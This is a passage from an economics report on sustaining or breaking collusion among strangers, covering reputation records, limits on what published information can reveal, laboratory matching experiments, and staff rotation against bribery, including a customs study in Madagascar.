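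How a group treats offenders also affects whether people report them. Wolitzky's survey describes work by Ali and Miller (2016, 2021) in which temporary exclusion can get people to tell the truth about others' standing, while permanent exclusion cannot.

A ban on conversation may not stop bidders from communicating. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that when many bids are possible, bidders can send messages in the trailing digits, as Cramton and Schwartz (2000) describe. The last three digits can take 1,000 values, enough to identify any one of 1,000 suppliers. An auctioneer who discloses bids can reduce this risk by rounding them.

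### Records that players can abandon or edit

A record is less of a threat if a player can get rid of it, which online may only require opening a new account. Friedman and Resnick show in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) that a large degree of cooperation can still emerge if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players.

In the Pittsburgh game, one bad encounter is enough to deter players from cheating and starting again under a new name. If a newcomer must collude once while an established partner competes, the newcomer gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. A cheater who returns under a new name suffers this loss in the next round, so it is discounted to 1.8, still more than the gain of 1 from cheating. Accepting the loss is also better than refusing to collude, because a newcomer who refuses remains a newcomer.

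Like the starting phases described earlier, dues also hurt honest newcomers. The established partner gains 1, so the pair loses 1 overall for each new name. In a bidding ring with dues, established firms would undercut each entrant until it had proved itself. Wolitzky adds that if players sometimes make mistakes, easy name changes put an upper limit on average payoffs, however patient the players are.

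Players may also influence what others write about them. Wolitzky reports that Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2013) found strong evidence of retaliation on eBay in 2006 and 2007, when buyers and sellers rated each other. Sellers often rated buyers shortly after buyers rated them, especially when both ratings were negative. In 2008, eBay switched to a system in which only sellers were rated.

In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2024) studies players who can erase individual entries from their records, as a restaurant might by bribing a customer to remove a bad review. New partners see the remaining entries but not how many times the player has played. Pei's main result, an anti-folk theorem, is that long-lived players almost never cooperate in any equilibrium.

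A player can always erase the latest entry and keep the present record, so the value of a record never falls. Cheating therefore does a player no lasting harm, and only the reward of a better record can motivate collusion. Because a record's value has an upper limit, players can be rewarded this way only a limited number of times. Suppose g = ℓ = 1 and players weight each round 0.9 times as much as the one before, apart from the risk of leaving the game. A player who colludes gives up 1 today, so colluding must raise the value of the record by at least 1/0.9. That value must lie between 0 and 2/(1−0.9) = 20, so a player will collude at most 18 times, or about 0.2 percent of the time in a life of 10,000 rounds. Pei's theorem also covers players who are much more patient than this.

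Players with shorter lives can sustain some collusion if g > ℓ. In Pei's construction, juniors have never colluded and seniors have colluded at least once. Seniors compete with everyone. Juniors collude with seniors, and sometimes with each other, to become seniors. If lives are too long, seniors make up most of the population and mostly meet each other, so becoming a senior is no longer worth what juniors give up for it.

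When players can selectively delete entries from their records and g ≤ ℓ, no collusion is possible in any equilibrium that survives small private differences in players' payoffs. With first-order records that players cannot erase, by contrast, g < ℓ helps collusion. Selective deletion also damages collusion more than easily replaced pseudonyms do, because a player who changes pseudonym loses the good entries along with the bad.

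Deletion and fear of retaliation may be common in practice. Pei cites Nosko and Tadelis (2015), who found that only 0.07 percent of eBay reviews were negative, although a survey found that a much larger share of buyers were dissatisfied.

### How much an operator can publish

An operator may have good reasons to publish some information, such as accountability or helping newcomers estimate prices. In *Repeated Games with Many Players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky show how much players can learn before collusion becomes possible in a group whose members all see the same signal after each round.

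The central assumption is that some independent noise affects every player's action. Without noise, one bit recording whether anyone competed would be enough for a group of any size, because a single deviation would change it and everyone could respond. With noise, someone in a large group competes by mistake in almost every round, so the bit nearly always records that someone competed.

Let K be the number of bits that the signal conveys about the players' actions. K is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible signals. The theorem is that if (1−δ)N/K is large, play is nearly myopic in every Nash equilibrium, meaning that the average player could gain very little in the current round by switching actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, players must then compete almost all the time unless the temptation is tiny.

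Take N = 10,000 and δ = 0.99, so that (1−δ)N = 100:

| Published after each round | K, at most | (1−δ)N/K, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the number of competitors exceeds a threshold | 1 | 100 |
| An average price on a scale with 1,000 steps | 10 | 10 |
| The exact number of competitors | 13 | 7.5 |
| The actions of 100 randomly chosen, named players | 100 | 1 |
| The action of every named player | 10,000 | 0.01 |

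To see why the number of bits matters, suppose that each player's action comes out wrong 5 percent of the time. If all 10,000 players try to collude, about 500 will appear to have competed, with a standard deviation of about 22. A published bit shows whether that number exceeds some threshold. Even at the most sensitive threshold, one player's decision to compete changes the bit only about 1.6 percent of the time. This pivot probability falls in inverse proportion to the square root of N, as in the earlier voting example.

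Publishing one bit for each of 100 regions, instead of one for the whole population, makes a player's decision about ten times as likely to change a published result, so regional statistics are more useful to colluders. With K published bits and N players, the average probability that a player's decision changes a result can reach the order of √(K/N), but no more.

The theorem describes how the requirements grow, but it doesn't give a precise safety limit. Its explicit bound on the average temptation is a constant times √(δK/((1−δ)N)), and the constant is large. At δ = 0.99, with 5 percent noise and the Pittsburgh payoffs, the population must exceed roughly 400,000 before the bound rules out universal collusion based on one bit. For 10,000 players, the ratios in the table show which publications carry more risk, but they don't prove that any of them is safe.

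### Random checks and collective punishment

Sugaya and Wolitzky's near-converse shows that the bound cannot be improved by much. Suppose that after each round the operator publishes the actions of about K randomly chosen players by name. Each player faces a check with probability K/N, and everyone competes from then on with a player who is found to have cheated. If actions are free of noise, one act of cheating gains g and leads to an expected loss of (K/N)·δ/(1−δ). Collusion therefore survives if

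**g ≤ (K/N) · δ/(1−δ)**.

With 100 checks per round among 10,000 players, the right side is 0.99. Checking one percent of the players is therefore almost enough to sustain collusion in the Pittsburgh game, and 102 checks would be enough.

The full theorem shows that a folk theorem holds for random checks if (1−δ)N·log N/K is small. The extra factor of log N, about 9 in this example, comes from how the proof handles noise. Players collect rewards and penalties over a long block of rounds, and one player with an extreme run of results can disrupt the scheme for everyone. Such a run is more likely to occur when there are more players. Whether colluders need the extra information is an open question.

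Punishment must target individuals here. A price war punishes everyone at once, and Sugaya and Wolitzky show that such collective punishment works in a large noisy group only if 1/(1−δ) is exponentially large in N, however precise the published information is.

For example, suppose the same 10,000 players, with 5 percent noise, stop colluding forever once the number of apparent competitors passes a threshold. If the threshold is near 500, mistakes end collusion almost immediately, so players have little to lose by competing. If it is much higher, collusion lasts longer, but one player's action almost never pushes the count past it. At δ = 0.99, the best threshold is about 538. Mistakes then end collusion after 25 rounds on average, and the threat deters only temptations up to about 0.07. With 100 random checks and the same noise, individual punishment can deter temptations up to about 0.8.

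More patience hardly helps the collective scheme. To deter a temptation of 1, the group would have to tolerate about 1,000 apparent competitors, twice the expected number. One player's action would then be decisive so rarely that δ would have to be within 10^−90 of 1.

An operator who suspects collusion should worry more about published sanctions, inspections or bids that identify individual firms than about a published price index. Publishing the results of random checks may help expose a cartel, but it can also help the cartel's members monitor one another.

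### Earlier theorems and differential privacy

The idea that players in a large group should behave almost myopically is older than this bound. Green (1980) and Sabourian (1990) studied what happens as N grows while δ stays fixed. They assumed the signal changes smoothly with the distribution of actions, so that one player among many hardly affects the signal. Sugaya and Wolitzky derive this property from independent noise and allow δ and N to change together.

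Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, connect the earlier results to differential privacy, a standard from computer science for protecting individuals in a database. In its simplest form, it requires that changing one person's data change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, where a small ε means strong privacy. In a repeated game, the data are the players' actions. If ε is small enough for a given δ, players act nearly myopically in every round of every equilibrium. The result covers private as well as public signals and gives an explicit bound rather than only a limit.

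This suggests adding random noise to published counts so that they cannot sustain collusion. Suppose the 10,000 players see only a published count of colluders, with g = ℓ = 1 and δ = 0.99, and the noise ensures that one player's action changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. Payoffs from the next round onward can differ by at most 3·99 = 297 in total. Competing today gains a player 1, so the count cannot deter competing if (e^ε−1)·297 < 1, which requires ε below about 0.0034. Adding fresh Laplace noise with an average size of about 300 to each count is a standard way to achieve this. The published share of colluders would then typically be off by three percentage points, which may be acceptable for a market report.

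The 2026 theorem scales better than earlier arguments of this kind. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that the earlier methods rule out collusion when (1−δ)²N is large relative to the number of bits. In the example, (1−δ)²N is 1, while (1−δ)N is 100. The earlier methods treat the incentive in each round separately, as if a player's whole future could depend on that round's signal, though a single signal cannot have this much influence in every round. If a group reviews a player's conduct over about 1/(1−δ) rounds, chance variation accumulates, and any single round is less likely to decide the outcome.

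### Aggregate and individual observations

The number of bits in a market price, a pollution level or a team's total output does not grow with the number of people whose actions determine it. Publishing a noisy price to more decimal places adds little useful information, because the extra digits mostly describe the noise. For this kind of information, (1−δ)N/K grows in proportion to N, and the bound becomes restrictive in large groups.

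Under random matching, by contrast, each player sees one partner's action. The 10,000 players in the example together receive up to 10,000 bits per round, and this total grows with the population, so (1−δ)N/K is only 0.01 however many players there are. The same is true of a rating system that records each player separately. The bound therefore provides almost no assurance against collusion in either case.

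Random matching weakens reputation by scattering information among the players. If all 10,000 players reported what they saw to one organiser, the organiser could identify most committed competitors after one round, whereas an individual player would need thousands. Gossip gathers these observations in a number of rounds proportional to log N, where N is the number of players, and a public label makes the relevant observation available immediately.

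## Experiments with people: fixed partners against random partners

Theory alone cannot settle whether strangers will collude, because competing in every round is always an equilibrium too. Experiments can help because an experimenter can change how people are matched while keeping the payoffs and the chance of another round the same.

### The Pittsburgh experiment in full

Duffy and Ochs had 344 students play the Pittsburgh game, the running example in this report, with g = ℓ = 1 and a continuation probability of 0.9. They ran 28 sessions, 22 with 14 students each and six with 6. A session lasted about 100 rounds, divided into around ten games of random length. Students with fixed partners got a new partner only when a new game began, while those with random partners were rematched after every round. Under both rules, students didn't know who their partners were.

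Full collusion was an equilibrium in all of these sessions, through grim trigger for the fixed pairs and through contagion for the rest. The percentages of collusive choices were:

| | First round of first game | First half of session | Second half of session | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed partners, 14 students** | 48.2 | 46.2 | 63.4 | 54.9 |
| **Random partners, 14 students** | 42.9 | 10.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
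| **Fixed partners, 6 students** | 50.0 | 39.9 | 63.4 | 50.5 |
| **Random partners, 6 students** | 55.6 | 17.8 | 12.1 | 14.9 |

Students behaved similarly under both rules at first, but their behavior diverged as they gained experience. In sessions with 14 students, collusion reached at least 48 percent in every session with fixed partners and no more than 17 percent in any with random partners.

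Contagion may have sped up the collapse of collusion that it is supposed to prevent. In an average session with random partners, six of the 14 students colluded in the first round, and each of them had a 5 in 13 chance of meeting another colluder. If all six had followed the contagion strategy, only about two would still have been willing to collude in the second round.

Collusion usually recovered a little at the start of each new game, because a few students tried again. In the first half of the sessions with random partners, 22 of 56 students colluded at least 10 percent of the time. In the second half only nine did, all in the same session.

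Duffy and Ochs found no significant effect of population size. With random partners, the groups of 6 colluded twice as often as the groups of 14, but there were only three sessions with one group size and four with the other, too few to detect a difference of that size reliably. The small group colluded more in 10 of the 12 possible pairings of a small group with a large one. The result suggests that population size has no large effect, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. Even the most collusive small group had a collusion rate of only 21 percent, lower than in any session with fixed partners.

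In four further sessions, Duffy and Ochs switched the matching rule partway through without warning. Two groups first learned to collude with fixed partners. When random matching began among the same people, collusion dropped at once and soon approached zero. The other two groups started with random partners and had stopped colluding by the time of the switch. They resumed colluding as soon as they had fixed partners and went on to reach high rates, perhaps even faster than groups that had not first played with random partners. The students were evidently responding to the matching rule, and a habit of trust did not carry over to random matching.

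Duffy and Ochs conclude that random matching tends to keep subjects from treating a session as a single game. Nash's objection that a long session with the same people is one large game therefore matters less in practice than Ellison's theorem might suggest.

### Students who would collude if others did

Collusion can be rare even when some students are willing to collude. In three more sessions of 14 students, Duffy and Ochs first asked them to play the game once and to state how many of the other 13 would have to collude before they would do so themselves. The computer then used that answer to play for one randomly chosen member of each pair, so students had a reason to answer honestly.

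Fourteen of the 42 students answered that they would never collude. The other 28 said they would collude if enough others did, and the number they required had a mean and median of 8. In the single game that followed, two, four and five students colluded in the three sessions, fewer than most of these 28 had required.

The same students then played the usual repeated games with random partners, and before every round they predicted how many of the others would collude. Collusion fell to 4.3 percent. A student's earlier answer, combined with the prediction for the round, correctly indicated the student's choice 89 percent of the time. The students seem to have treated each round much like a single encounter. Learning how few people colluded in the first game may have discouraged some of them from colluding, although the collusion rate was not significantly lower than in the ordinary sessions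 with random partners.

Two thirds of the students were thus open to colluding but did not expect enough others to join them. Such expectations are self-confirming, because a student who expects competition competes, which gives the students they meet another reason to expect it.

### Showing students what their partner did last

In theory, a little information about a new partner can be enough to sustain collusion, so Duffy and Ochs also tested two kinds of information in groups of 14. In four sessions, students saw the average payoff from their new partner's previous encounter. An average of 20 cents meant both players had colluded, and 10 cents meant both had competed. An average of 15 cents meant one had cheated the other, but students couldn't tell which. In three other sessions, students saw whether their new partner had colluded or competed in the previous round.

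Collusion averaged 17.6 percent with the first kind of information and 17.3 percent with the second. Only the first differed significantly from the 7.5 percent without information. Both were far below the rate for fixed partners.

The second result tests the 5/9 rule from the previous section, which would have sustained full collusion in these sessions. The rule requires players to randomise in exactly the right proportion, so it is not surprising that students did not find it. Duffy and Ochs also cite a 2000 experiment by Schwartz, Young and Zvinakis. Disclosing parts of a player's history to new partners had a large effect at first, but collusion still declined as subjects gained experience.

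### Small groups that did collude

Camera and Casari (2009), in *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, found much more collusion among strangers. They recruited 160 students at Purdue University and divided them into groups of four. In each round, the computer split every group into two random pairs. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.95, so games lasted 20 rounds on average. Each student played five games and never shared a group with the same person twice.

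Two players earned 25 points each if both colluded and 10 each if both competed. A player who cheated a colluder earned 30, and the colluder earned 5. On the usual scale, g and ℓ are both one third, compared with 1 in Pittsburgh. Contagion can sustain collusion in these groups if δ is at least 0.443, which is less than half the value used in the experiment.

The experiment had four versions, each with 50 groups:

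| What players could see or do | Collusive choices |
|---|---|
| See their own encounters only, without names | 59.5% |
| See everyone's actions, without names | 58.6% |
| See their own encounters only, without names, and pay to punish a partner | 74.2% |
| See everyone's full history, with identities | 81.5% |

In the first version, the closest to the Pittsburgh sessions, collusion rose from 55 percent in the first two games to 67 percent in the last two. Experience therefore had opposite effects on behaviour in the two experiments.

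Camera and Casari also looked at how people reacted to being cheated. In the first version, a player whose partner had competed became about 45 to 55 percentage points less likely to collude for the rest of the game. This resembles contagion, but about 40 percent of choices did not fit a strict version of it. These choices slowed the spread of competition, though players still carried out the threat often enough for it to matter.

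In the version with identities, players became roughly 40 percentage points less likely to collude with the particular person who had cheated them, but reacted much less to cheating elsewhere in the group. Most ignored what their current partner had done to other people, even though the screen showed it. This is pairwise punishment, and it was strong enough to sustain collusion. With g = 1/3 and three possible partners, the formula from the second section requires a δ of only 0.5.

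This preference for private revenge may explain why anonymous information about the whole group had no effect. In theory, the information makes collusion easier, lowering the required δ from 0.443 to 0.25, because everyone can respond as soon as anyone competes. But players can use it only by punishing people at random for something that happened to someone else.

The option to punish a partner directly worked better than theory predicts. Players could pay 5 points to take 10 from the person they had just faced. The threat should not be credible, since paying brings no benefit to an anonymous player who will be paired at random again. Yet colluders who had just been cheated paid 58 percent of the time. Of those who paid, 76 percent colluded in the next round, compared with 47 percent of those who did not. People who are inclined to punish may differ in other ways too, but the payment seems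 to have substituted for contagion, perhaps because players who had punished the cheater had less reason to retaliate against their next partner.

### What explains the gap

Anonymous strangers colluded 59.5 percent of the time at Purdue and 7.5 percent of the time in Pittsburgh. To explain the gap, Camera and Casari point to Purdue's smaller groups, lower temptation to defect and higher chance of another round. To isolate the effect of group size, they ran four more sessions at Purdue with groups of 14 and left the payoffs and the continuation probability unchanged. Collusion fell to 23.6 percent.

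Group size therefore accounts for a large part of the gap, though it is hard to say exactly how much, because the groups of 14 played only one game, while the groups of four played five and improved as they went along. Experience also complicates the remaining difference, between 23.6 and 7.5 percent. That difference could come from the lower temptation and the longer games, but also from the Pittsburgh students becoming discouraged over about ten games. Even in the first half of their sessions, however, they colluded only 10.5 percent of the time, so experience is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

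### Replacing people with robots

A player who competes among strangers may have miscalculated the consequences or may doubt that the others will collude. To separate these explanations, Duffy and Xie had 93 students at the University of California, Irvine, play in populations of 12 that included computer players. The computer players followed the contagion strategy, which the instructions described exactly. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.75.

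As before, n is the number of players per game and α the extra payoff from competing. The students' rates of collusion were:

| Humans and robots | Players per game (n) | Extra payoff α | Does contagion deter cheating? | Collusion by humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 11 | 6 | 0.5 | Yes | 80% |
| 1 and 11 | 6 | 0.6 | Yes | 80% |
| 1 and 11 | 2 | 0.3 | Yes | 69% |
| 1 and 11 | 3 | 0.6 | No | 44% |
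| 1 and 11 | 2 | 0.5 | No | 36% |
| 2 and 10 | 6 | 0.5 | Yes | 42% |
| 6 and 6 | 6 | 0.5 | Yes | 6% and 10% (two sessions) |

With 11 robots, students responded to the incentives rather well, colluding much more often where cheating would have been unprofitable. In the first of these treatments, collusion reached 87 percent in the second half of the session. Students had to work out how soon their own cheating would come back to hurt them, and many learned this by trying it.

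Adding one other human cut collusion by almost half. Of the nine pairs in the two-human populations, three always colluded in the last three games, three always competed, and three did something in between. With six humans, collusion nearly disappeared.

These students had received the same explanation of the robots' rule as the students who played only with robots, and the two groups' first-round choices did not differ significantly. Neither poor arithmetic nor ignorance of contagion easily explains the drop. Duffy and Xie attribute it to strategic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what the other humans will do. With six players per game, one doubter who competes in the first round is enough to set off contagion in half of the population.

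The results with robots also show how much collusion depends on who is in the population. Robots that collude conditionally and start by colluding bring out collusion in people. Robots that compete should reduce it, and a meta-analysis of market experiments supports this. Engel (2015), in *Tacit Collusion*, found that collusion was 33 percentage points lower when some of the sellers were computers programmed to play the competitive one-shot equilibrium.

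### Prices in laboratory markets

Sellers can choose among many prices, rather than the two choices in a prisoner's dilemma. *Re-matching, Information and Sequencing Effects in Posted Offer Markets* (Davis, Korenok and Reilly, 2007) compared fixed and randomly matched groups of sellers in an experiment with 144 students at Virginia Commonwealth University. Each student took part in two sequences of 160 periods, one in markets with two sellers and one in markets with three.

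Each unit cost the seller $2, and a computer bought up to nine units at no more than $6 each, starting with the cheapest. The sellers together could supply 12 units. With two sellers, each had six units, so the one with the higher price could still sell three. A seller charging $6 was therefore sure of a profit of at least 3 × (6−2) = $12, and had no reason to charge less than $4, the price at which selling all six units also earned $12. With three sellers of four units each, the one with the highest price could count on selling only one unit, which lowered the limit to $3. If sellers met only once, they would pick prices at random between the lower limit and $6, averaging $4.78 with two sellers and $3.52 with three.

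In the last third of the sequences, the average prices over the four variants of each market were:

| | One-shot prediction | Random groups | Fixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three sellers** | $3.52 | $4.33 | $4.94 |
| **Two sellers** | $4.78 | $4.94 | $5.01 |

The four variants differ in whether sellers knew the supply and demand conditions and in whether the market came first or second in the session. With three sellers, rematching lowered late prices by 49 to 67 cents, and the difference was significant in three of the four variants. With two sellers, the difference was significant in only one variant, and in another the rematched sellers charged more.

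Even where rematching lowered prices, they stayed well above the one-shot level. Rematching removed about 61 cents of the $1.42 excess, less than half. The effect was much weaker than in the prisoner's dilemma, where random matching almost eliminated collusion. The sellers also knew that each sequence would last 160 periods, so strict backward induction predicts no collusion even in the fixed groups.

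Davis and colleagues suggest that the effect with three sellers appeared late because fixed groups needed many periods to learn to coordinate. The effect may have been weaker with two sellers because there was less collusion to remove. Two sellers already earn a good profit without colluding, so they have less to lose if collusion breaks down. By the grim-trigger formula, a fixed pair needs a δ of 0.5 to sustain the top price in this market, while a fixed group of three needs only one third.

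Rematching also made markets more alike. With two sellers, average prices varied about four times as much between fixed pairs as between rematched sequences. Some fixed pairs colluded successfully while others competed, and each pair's history continued to shape its prices. Mixing the sellers averages out these differences. The variation among fixed pairs also makes it hard to establish a statistical difference between fixed and random matching with two sellers.

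### When rematching seems to raise prices

An earlier meta-analysis by Engel (2006) appeared to contradict these results. Davis and colleagues report that it found higher prices in experiments with rematching than in experiments with fixed groups. But in the experiments that tested both rules in the same market, prices did not differ significantly between the two.

The two findings are compatible because experimenters do not choose a matching rule at random. Davis and colleagues suggest that experimenters may have used rematching mainly in markets that were already prone to high prices, for instance to rule out repeated interaction as the cause. Suppose that rematching lowers collusion by 10 percentage points everywhere, from 60 to 50 percent in collusive markets and from 20 to 10 percent in competitive ones. If 80 percent of the rematched experiments but only 20 percent of the others use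 a collusive market, average collusion is 42 percent with rematching and 28 percent without. Rematching then seems to raise collusion by 14 points, even though it lowers collusion in both kinds of market.

Experiments that vary only the matching rule avoid this problem, and they deserve more weight. Their null result in the 2006 data may partly reflect short sessions. Davis and colleagues found the most consistent effect in the last third of 160 periods, and no rematching experiment in the 2006 data ran for that many periods.

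The newer meta-analysis covers 657 treatments from 140 publications and measures collusion on a scale from 0 percent at the competitive price or quantity to 100 percent at the sellers' joint optimum. It shows that collusion depends heavily on factors that the matching experiments excluded. Letting sellers announce prices or quantities raised collusion by 15 points, and free written communication raised it by about 25. Managers colluded 21 points more than students, although this difference is not significant after accounting for correlation between results from the same publication. Experiments with students who may not talk are a convenient way to test tacit collusion, but they probably make random matching look more effective than it would be among experienced firms that can communicate.

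Engel's meta-analysis left out 46 papers on auctions because they form a separate literature, so it cannot show whether rematching bidders breaks up a bidding ring.

### Public goods games

In a public goods game, each player decides how much of their money to put into a common pot. The pot benefits everyone equally, but each player would earn more by contributing nothing. Experimenters have compared fixed and random groups in such games many times, usually with a known number of rounds. According to Duffy and Ochs, Andreoni and Croson (2002) reviewed several of these studies and found that rematching had inconsistent effects.

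The mixed results fit the structure of the game. With a known last round, selfish players should contribute nothing with either fixed or random partners, so any contributions must come from something else, such as generosity or confusion, which need not depend on meeting again. Punishment is also imprecise, because a player who stops contributing to punish one free rider hurts everyone else in the group, including those who contributed.

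Duffy and Ochs describe one experiment by Palfrey and Rosenthal (1994) that had no known end and in which the group received the benefit only if enough members contributed. Fixed groups cooperated more than random ones, but by much less than the theory predicted. Players did not know each other's costs of contributing and had many equilibria to choose from, which made it harder to see what to coordinate on.

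### How behaviour depends on population size

In theory, players need to be only slightly more patient to sustain collusion through contagion in a larger population. In the experiments, collusion fell much more sharply as the population grew than this would suggest. The table below compares the four anonymous populations. Its values for cheating and colluding come from the formula for expected contagion and assume that everyone else follows the contagion strategy.

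| | Population | Value of cheating | Value of colluding | Collusion observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duffy and Ochs | 14 | 6.1 | 10 | 7.5% |
| Duffy and Ochs | 6 | 4.4 | 10 | 14.9% |
| Camera and Casari | 14 | 4.4 | 20 | 23.6% |
| Camera and Casari | 4 | 2.4 | 20 | 59.5% |

Colluding is worth more than cheating in all four cases, so the threat of contagion should have been enough to deter cheating in each. But collusion increased gradually with the advantage of colluding over cheating. At Purdue, the lowest δ at which contagion deters cheating is 0.44 with 4 players and about 0.65 with 14. The actual δ was 0.95, far above both, yet going from 4 to 14 players cut collusion by more than half.

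Some of that drop may have occurred because the threat of punishment was not credible. With a temptation of only one third, victims in the Purdue groups of 14 would do better to slow the contagion than to join it, so the strategy would need restarts like Ellison's. The random number that ended each game could have signalled these restarts, as in Pittsburgh. But a lack of credibility cannot explain the low rates in Pittsburgh, where victims had good reason to punish.

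The chance that somebody starts by competing is probably more important. In the first rounds of the Purdue games, 73.5 percent of players in the anonymous groups of four colluded. If each player colludes with that probability independently, everyone colludes in 54 percent of pairs, 29 percent of groups of four and 1 percent of groups of 14. The actual share for groups of four was 36 percent. The probability that everyone starts by colluding shrinks exponentially with N, as it did for groups that might contain a committed competitor.

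The number of players in each game has a similar effect, and people's behaviour can even be the opposite of what theory predicts. Duffy and Xie's theorem implies that larger groups make contagion more effective if the temptation α stays the same, and people playing with 11 robots did collude more in larger groups. To study groups of people, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) varied the number of players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma while holding constant the lowest δ at which collusion is an equilibrium. They found that larger groups colluded less and attribute this to greater strategic uncertainty, since each additional player adds doubt about what the others will do. The effect was weaker for payoffs that already produced little collusion.

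In Engel's data on markets, collusion averaged 56 percent with two sellers, 44 percent with three and 30 percent with four. Once related results are grouped by publication, the difference between two and four sellers is significant, but the difference between two and three is not. Most of these sellers competed for the same customers in every period, so the averages show how collusion varies with the size of a market, not with the size of the pool from which an organiser draws partners. The experiments with random pairs used pools of at most 14 people. A procurement office with hundreds of suppliers is well outside that range, though its suppliers usually know each other's names, unlike the students in Pittsburgh.

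## Random assignment of officials, auditors and reviewers

Institutions also use random assignment against a different kind of collusion, between someone who makes a decision and someone who benefits from it. A firm may bribe the official who handles its application, a factory may pay an auditor for a clean report, and two researchers may agree to praise each other's papers. The payment and the favour usually come at different times, so whoever acts second needs a reason to keep the bargain, such as expecting to deal with the same person again.

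### Staff rotation against bribery

In June 1998, the German federal government issued a directive on rotating staff in areas prone to corruption. The effect of rotation is hard to measure in real offices, because bribery is secret and governments usually introduce such measures after a scandal, when officials are more careful anyway. Abbink (1999) therefore tested rotation in a laboratory at the University of Bonn. The study, *Staff Rotation*, appeared in a journal in 2004 as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*.

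In each of 30 rounds, a student playing a firm could pay a fee of 2 talers, the experiment's currency, to offer an official a bribe of up to 9 talers. An official who accepted received three times the bribe. The official then chose between an honest decision, which paid both players 36 talers, and a corrupt one, which paid the firm 56 and the official 30. A corrupt decision also cost each of the 16 other participants 3 talers, more in total than the pair could gain. Every accepted bribe carried a 0.3 percent risk that both players would lose all their earnings and have to stop playing.

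With a bribe of 6 talers and a corrupt decision, both players earn 48. But an official who takes the bribe and then decides honestly earns 54, and the firm can respond only in later rounds. Abbink paired 54 students at random in every round and compared them with 18 fixed pairs from an earlier experiment that used the same game:

| | Fixed pairs | New partner each round |
|---|---|---|
| **Average bribe offered** | 2.93 talers | 1.65 talers |
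| **Rounds with a corrupt decision** | 43.3% | 14.3% |
| **Extra bribe offered after a corrupt decision, compared with an honest one** | 3.43 talers | 1.20 talers |
| **Average payoff per round** | 29.59 talers | 32.22 talers |

Random matching reduced bribes by 44 percent and corrupt decisions by 67 percent. Corrupt decisions fell more because officials also became less likely to return the favour when offered a bribe. As in the laboratory markets, people with fixed partners colluded even though they knew which round would be the last.

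To obtain more independent observations, Abbink drew partners from groups of only three firms and three officials without telling the students, who had reason to think the pool was much larger. An official therefore met the same firm in about ten of the 30 rounds. Meeting that often would be enough to sustain bribery in an open-ended version of the game in which players recognise each other. An official who cheats gains 6 talers and then loses 12 at every later meeting with that firm. Leaving aside the small risk of disqualification, bribery requires a δ of at least 1/3 with a fixed partner, 0.6 with three possible partners and 0.98 with a hundred. The students' anonymity and their belief that the pool was large probably contributed to the effect. Neither condition holds in a licensing office with three case officers whose names every applicant knows.

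### Later bribery experiments

Rotation has changed the behaviour of officials more consistently than that of firms. Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, found that officials in both countries more often kept the bribe without returning the favour when their partners changed. This protects the public from bad decisions, even though the official has still taken a bribe. German firms anticipated the officials' behaviour and offered fewer and smaller bribes, but the change among Chinese firms was not significant.

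In *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020) studied officials who had committed to returning the favour if they accepted a bribe. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer bad decisions.

*Improving Truthful Reporting of Polluting Firms by Rotating Inspectors* (Shen, Betz and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which three parties could collude. A firm could understate its emissions, a verifier could confirm the false report, and an official could fail to check it. Complete rotation made firms and verifiers significantly more truthful, but incomplete rotation did not. One lasting relationship may be enough to sustain collusion, although the groups with incomplete rotation were smaller, which makes an effect harder to detect. No form of rotation significantly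 changed the officials' behavior.

### What rotation costs an office

Abbink's experiment measured the benefits of rotation but not its drawbacks. Officials who change jobs regularly need more training and broader qualifications, which tends to raise salaries, and they know less about the cases they take over. An inspector who has dealt with a careful importer for years may know which of its shipments need checking, while a new inspector has to learn this.

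Rotation can also weaken honest cooperation. Abbink describes an experiment by Gächter and Falk (1999) in which employers offered wages and workers chose how hard to work. Workers and employers reciprocated less when they would never meet again than when they stayed together. Repaying a generous wage with extra effort harms nobody, but it depends on repeated contact, as bribery does. As in the model of teams by Bendor and colleagues, rotation fast enough to end bribery may also end this cooperation.

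### Manipulating the draw at a customs port

Some customs administrations move officials between offices at regular intervals, which U4, an anti-corruption research centre, calls geographic rotation. Many also have software assign each import declaration to an inspector at random. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) studies random assignment at Toamasina, Madagascar's main port, using records from 2015 to 2018.

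Chalendard and colleagues compared how often each inspector handled each customs broker's declarations with how often a random draw would have paired them. About 10 percent of declarations went to inspectors who handled that broker's declarations more often than chance could explain. These declarations tended to involve higher tax rates and suspiciously low prices, yet the inspectors cleared them faster and reported fraud less often. The researchers estimate that without this collusion, these declarations would have brought in 26 percent more tax, raising the port's total revenue by 3 percent. They did not observe any bribes, but the most plausible explanation is that brokers paid IT staff or the port manager to choose the inspector.

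After seeing the early results, the head of customs had an outside company draw inspectors at random. The suspicious pairings almost disappeared in November 2017 but returned about four months later. IT staff had found a way to switch off the automatic message that notified the company of a new declaration. About 7 percent of declarations never entered the draw, and these went disproportionately to inspectors who had been suspiciously paired with the same brokers before. Customs eventually ended the manipulation by improving its IT system.

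Brokers went to such lengths to avoid the draw that it must have been an obstacle to them, even though it would not have prevented repeated contact. The port had about 16 inspectors, and an average broker filed 173 declarations every six months, so a fair draw would still have paired the same broker and inspector about 11 times in that period. But it would have limited brokers' access to the most corrupt inspectors. In a typical half-year, two inspectors accounted for 55 percent of the lost revenue. A fair draw would have sent those two only about one in eight of a broker's declarations, and the broker could not have chosen which declarations they received.

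The study cannot show how much corruption remains under a fair draw, because its method detects only pairs that meet too often. It would miss a broker who had an arrangement with every inspector, since that broker would have no unusual pairings.

### Auditors whom the plant cannot choose

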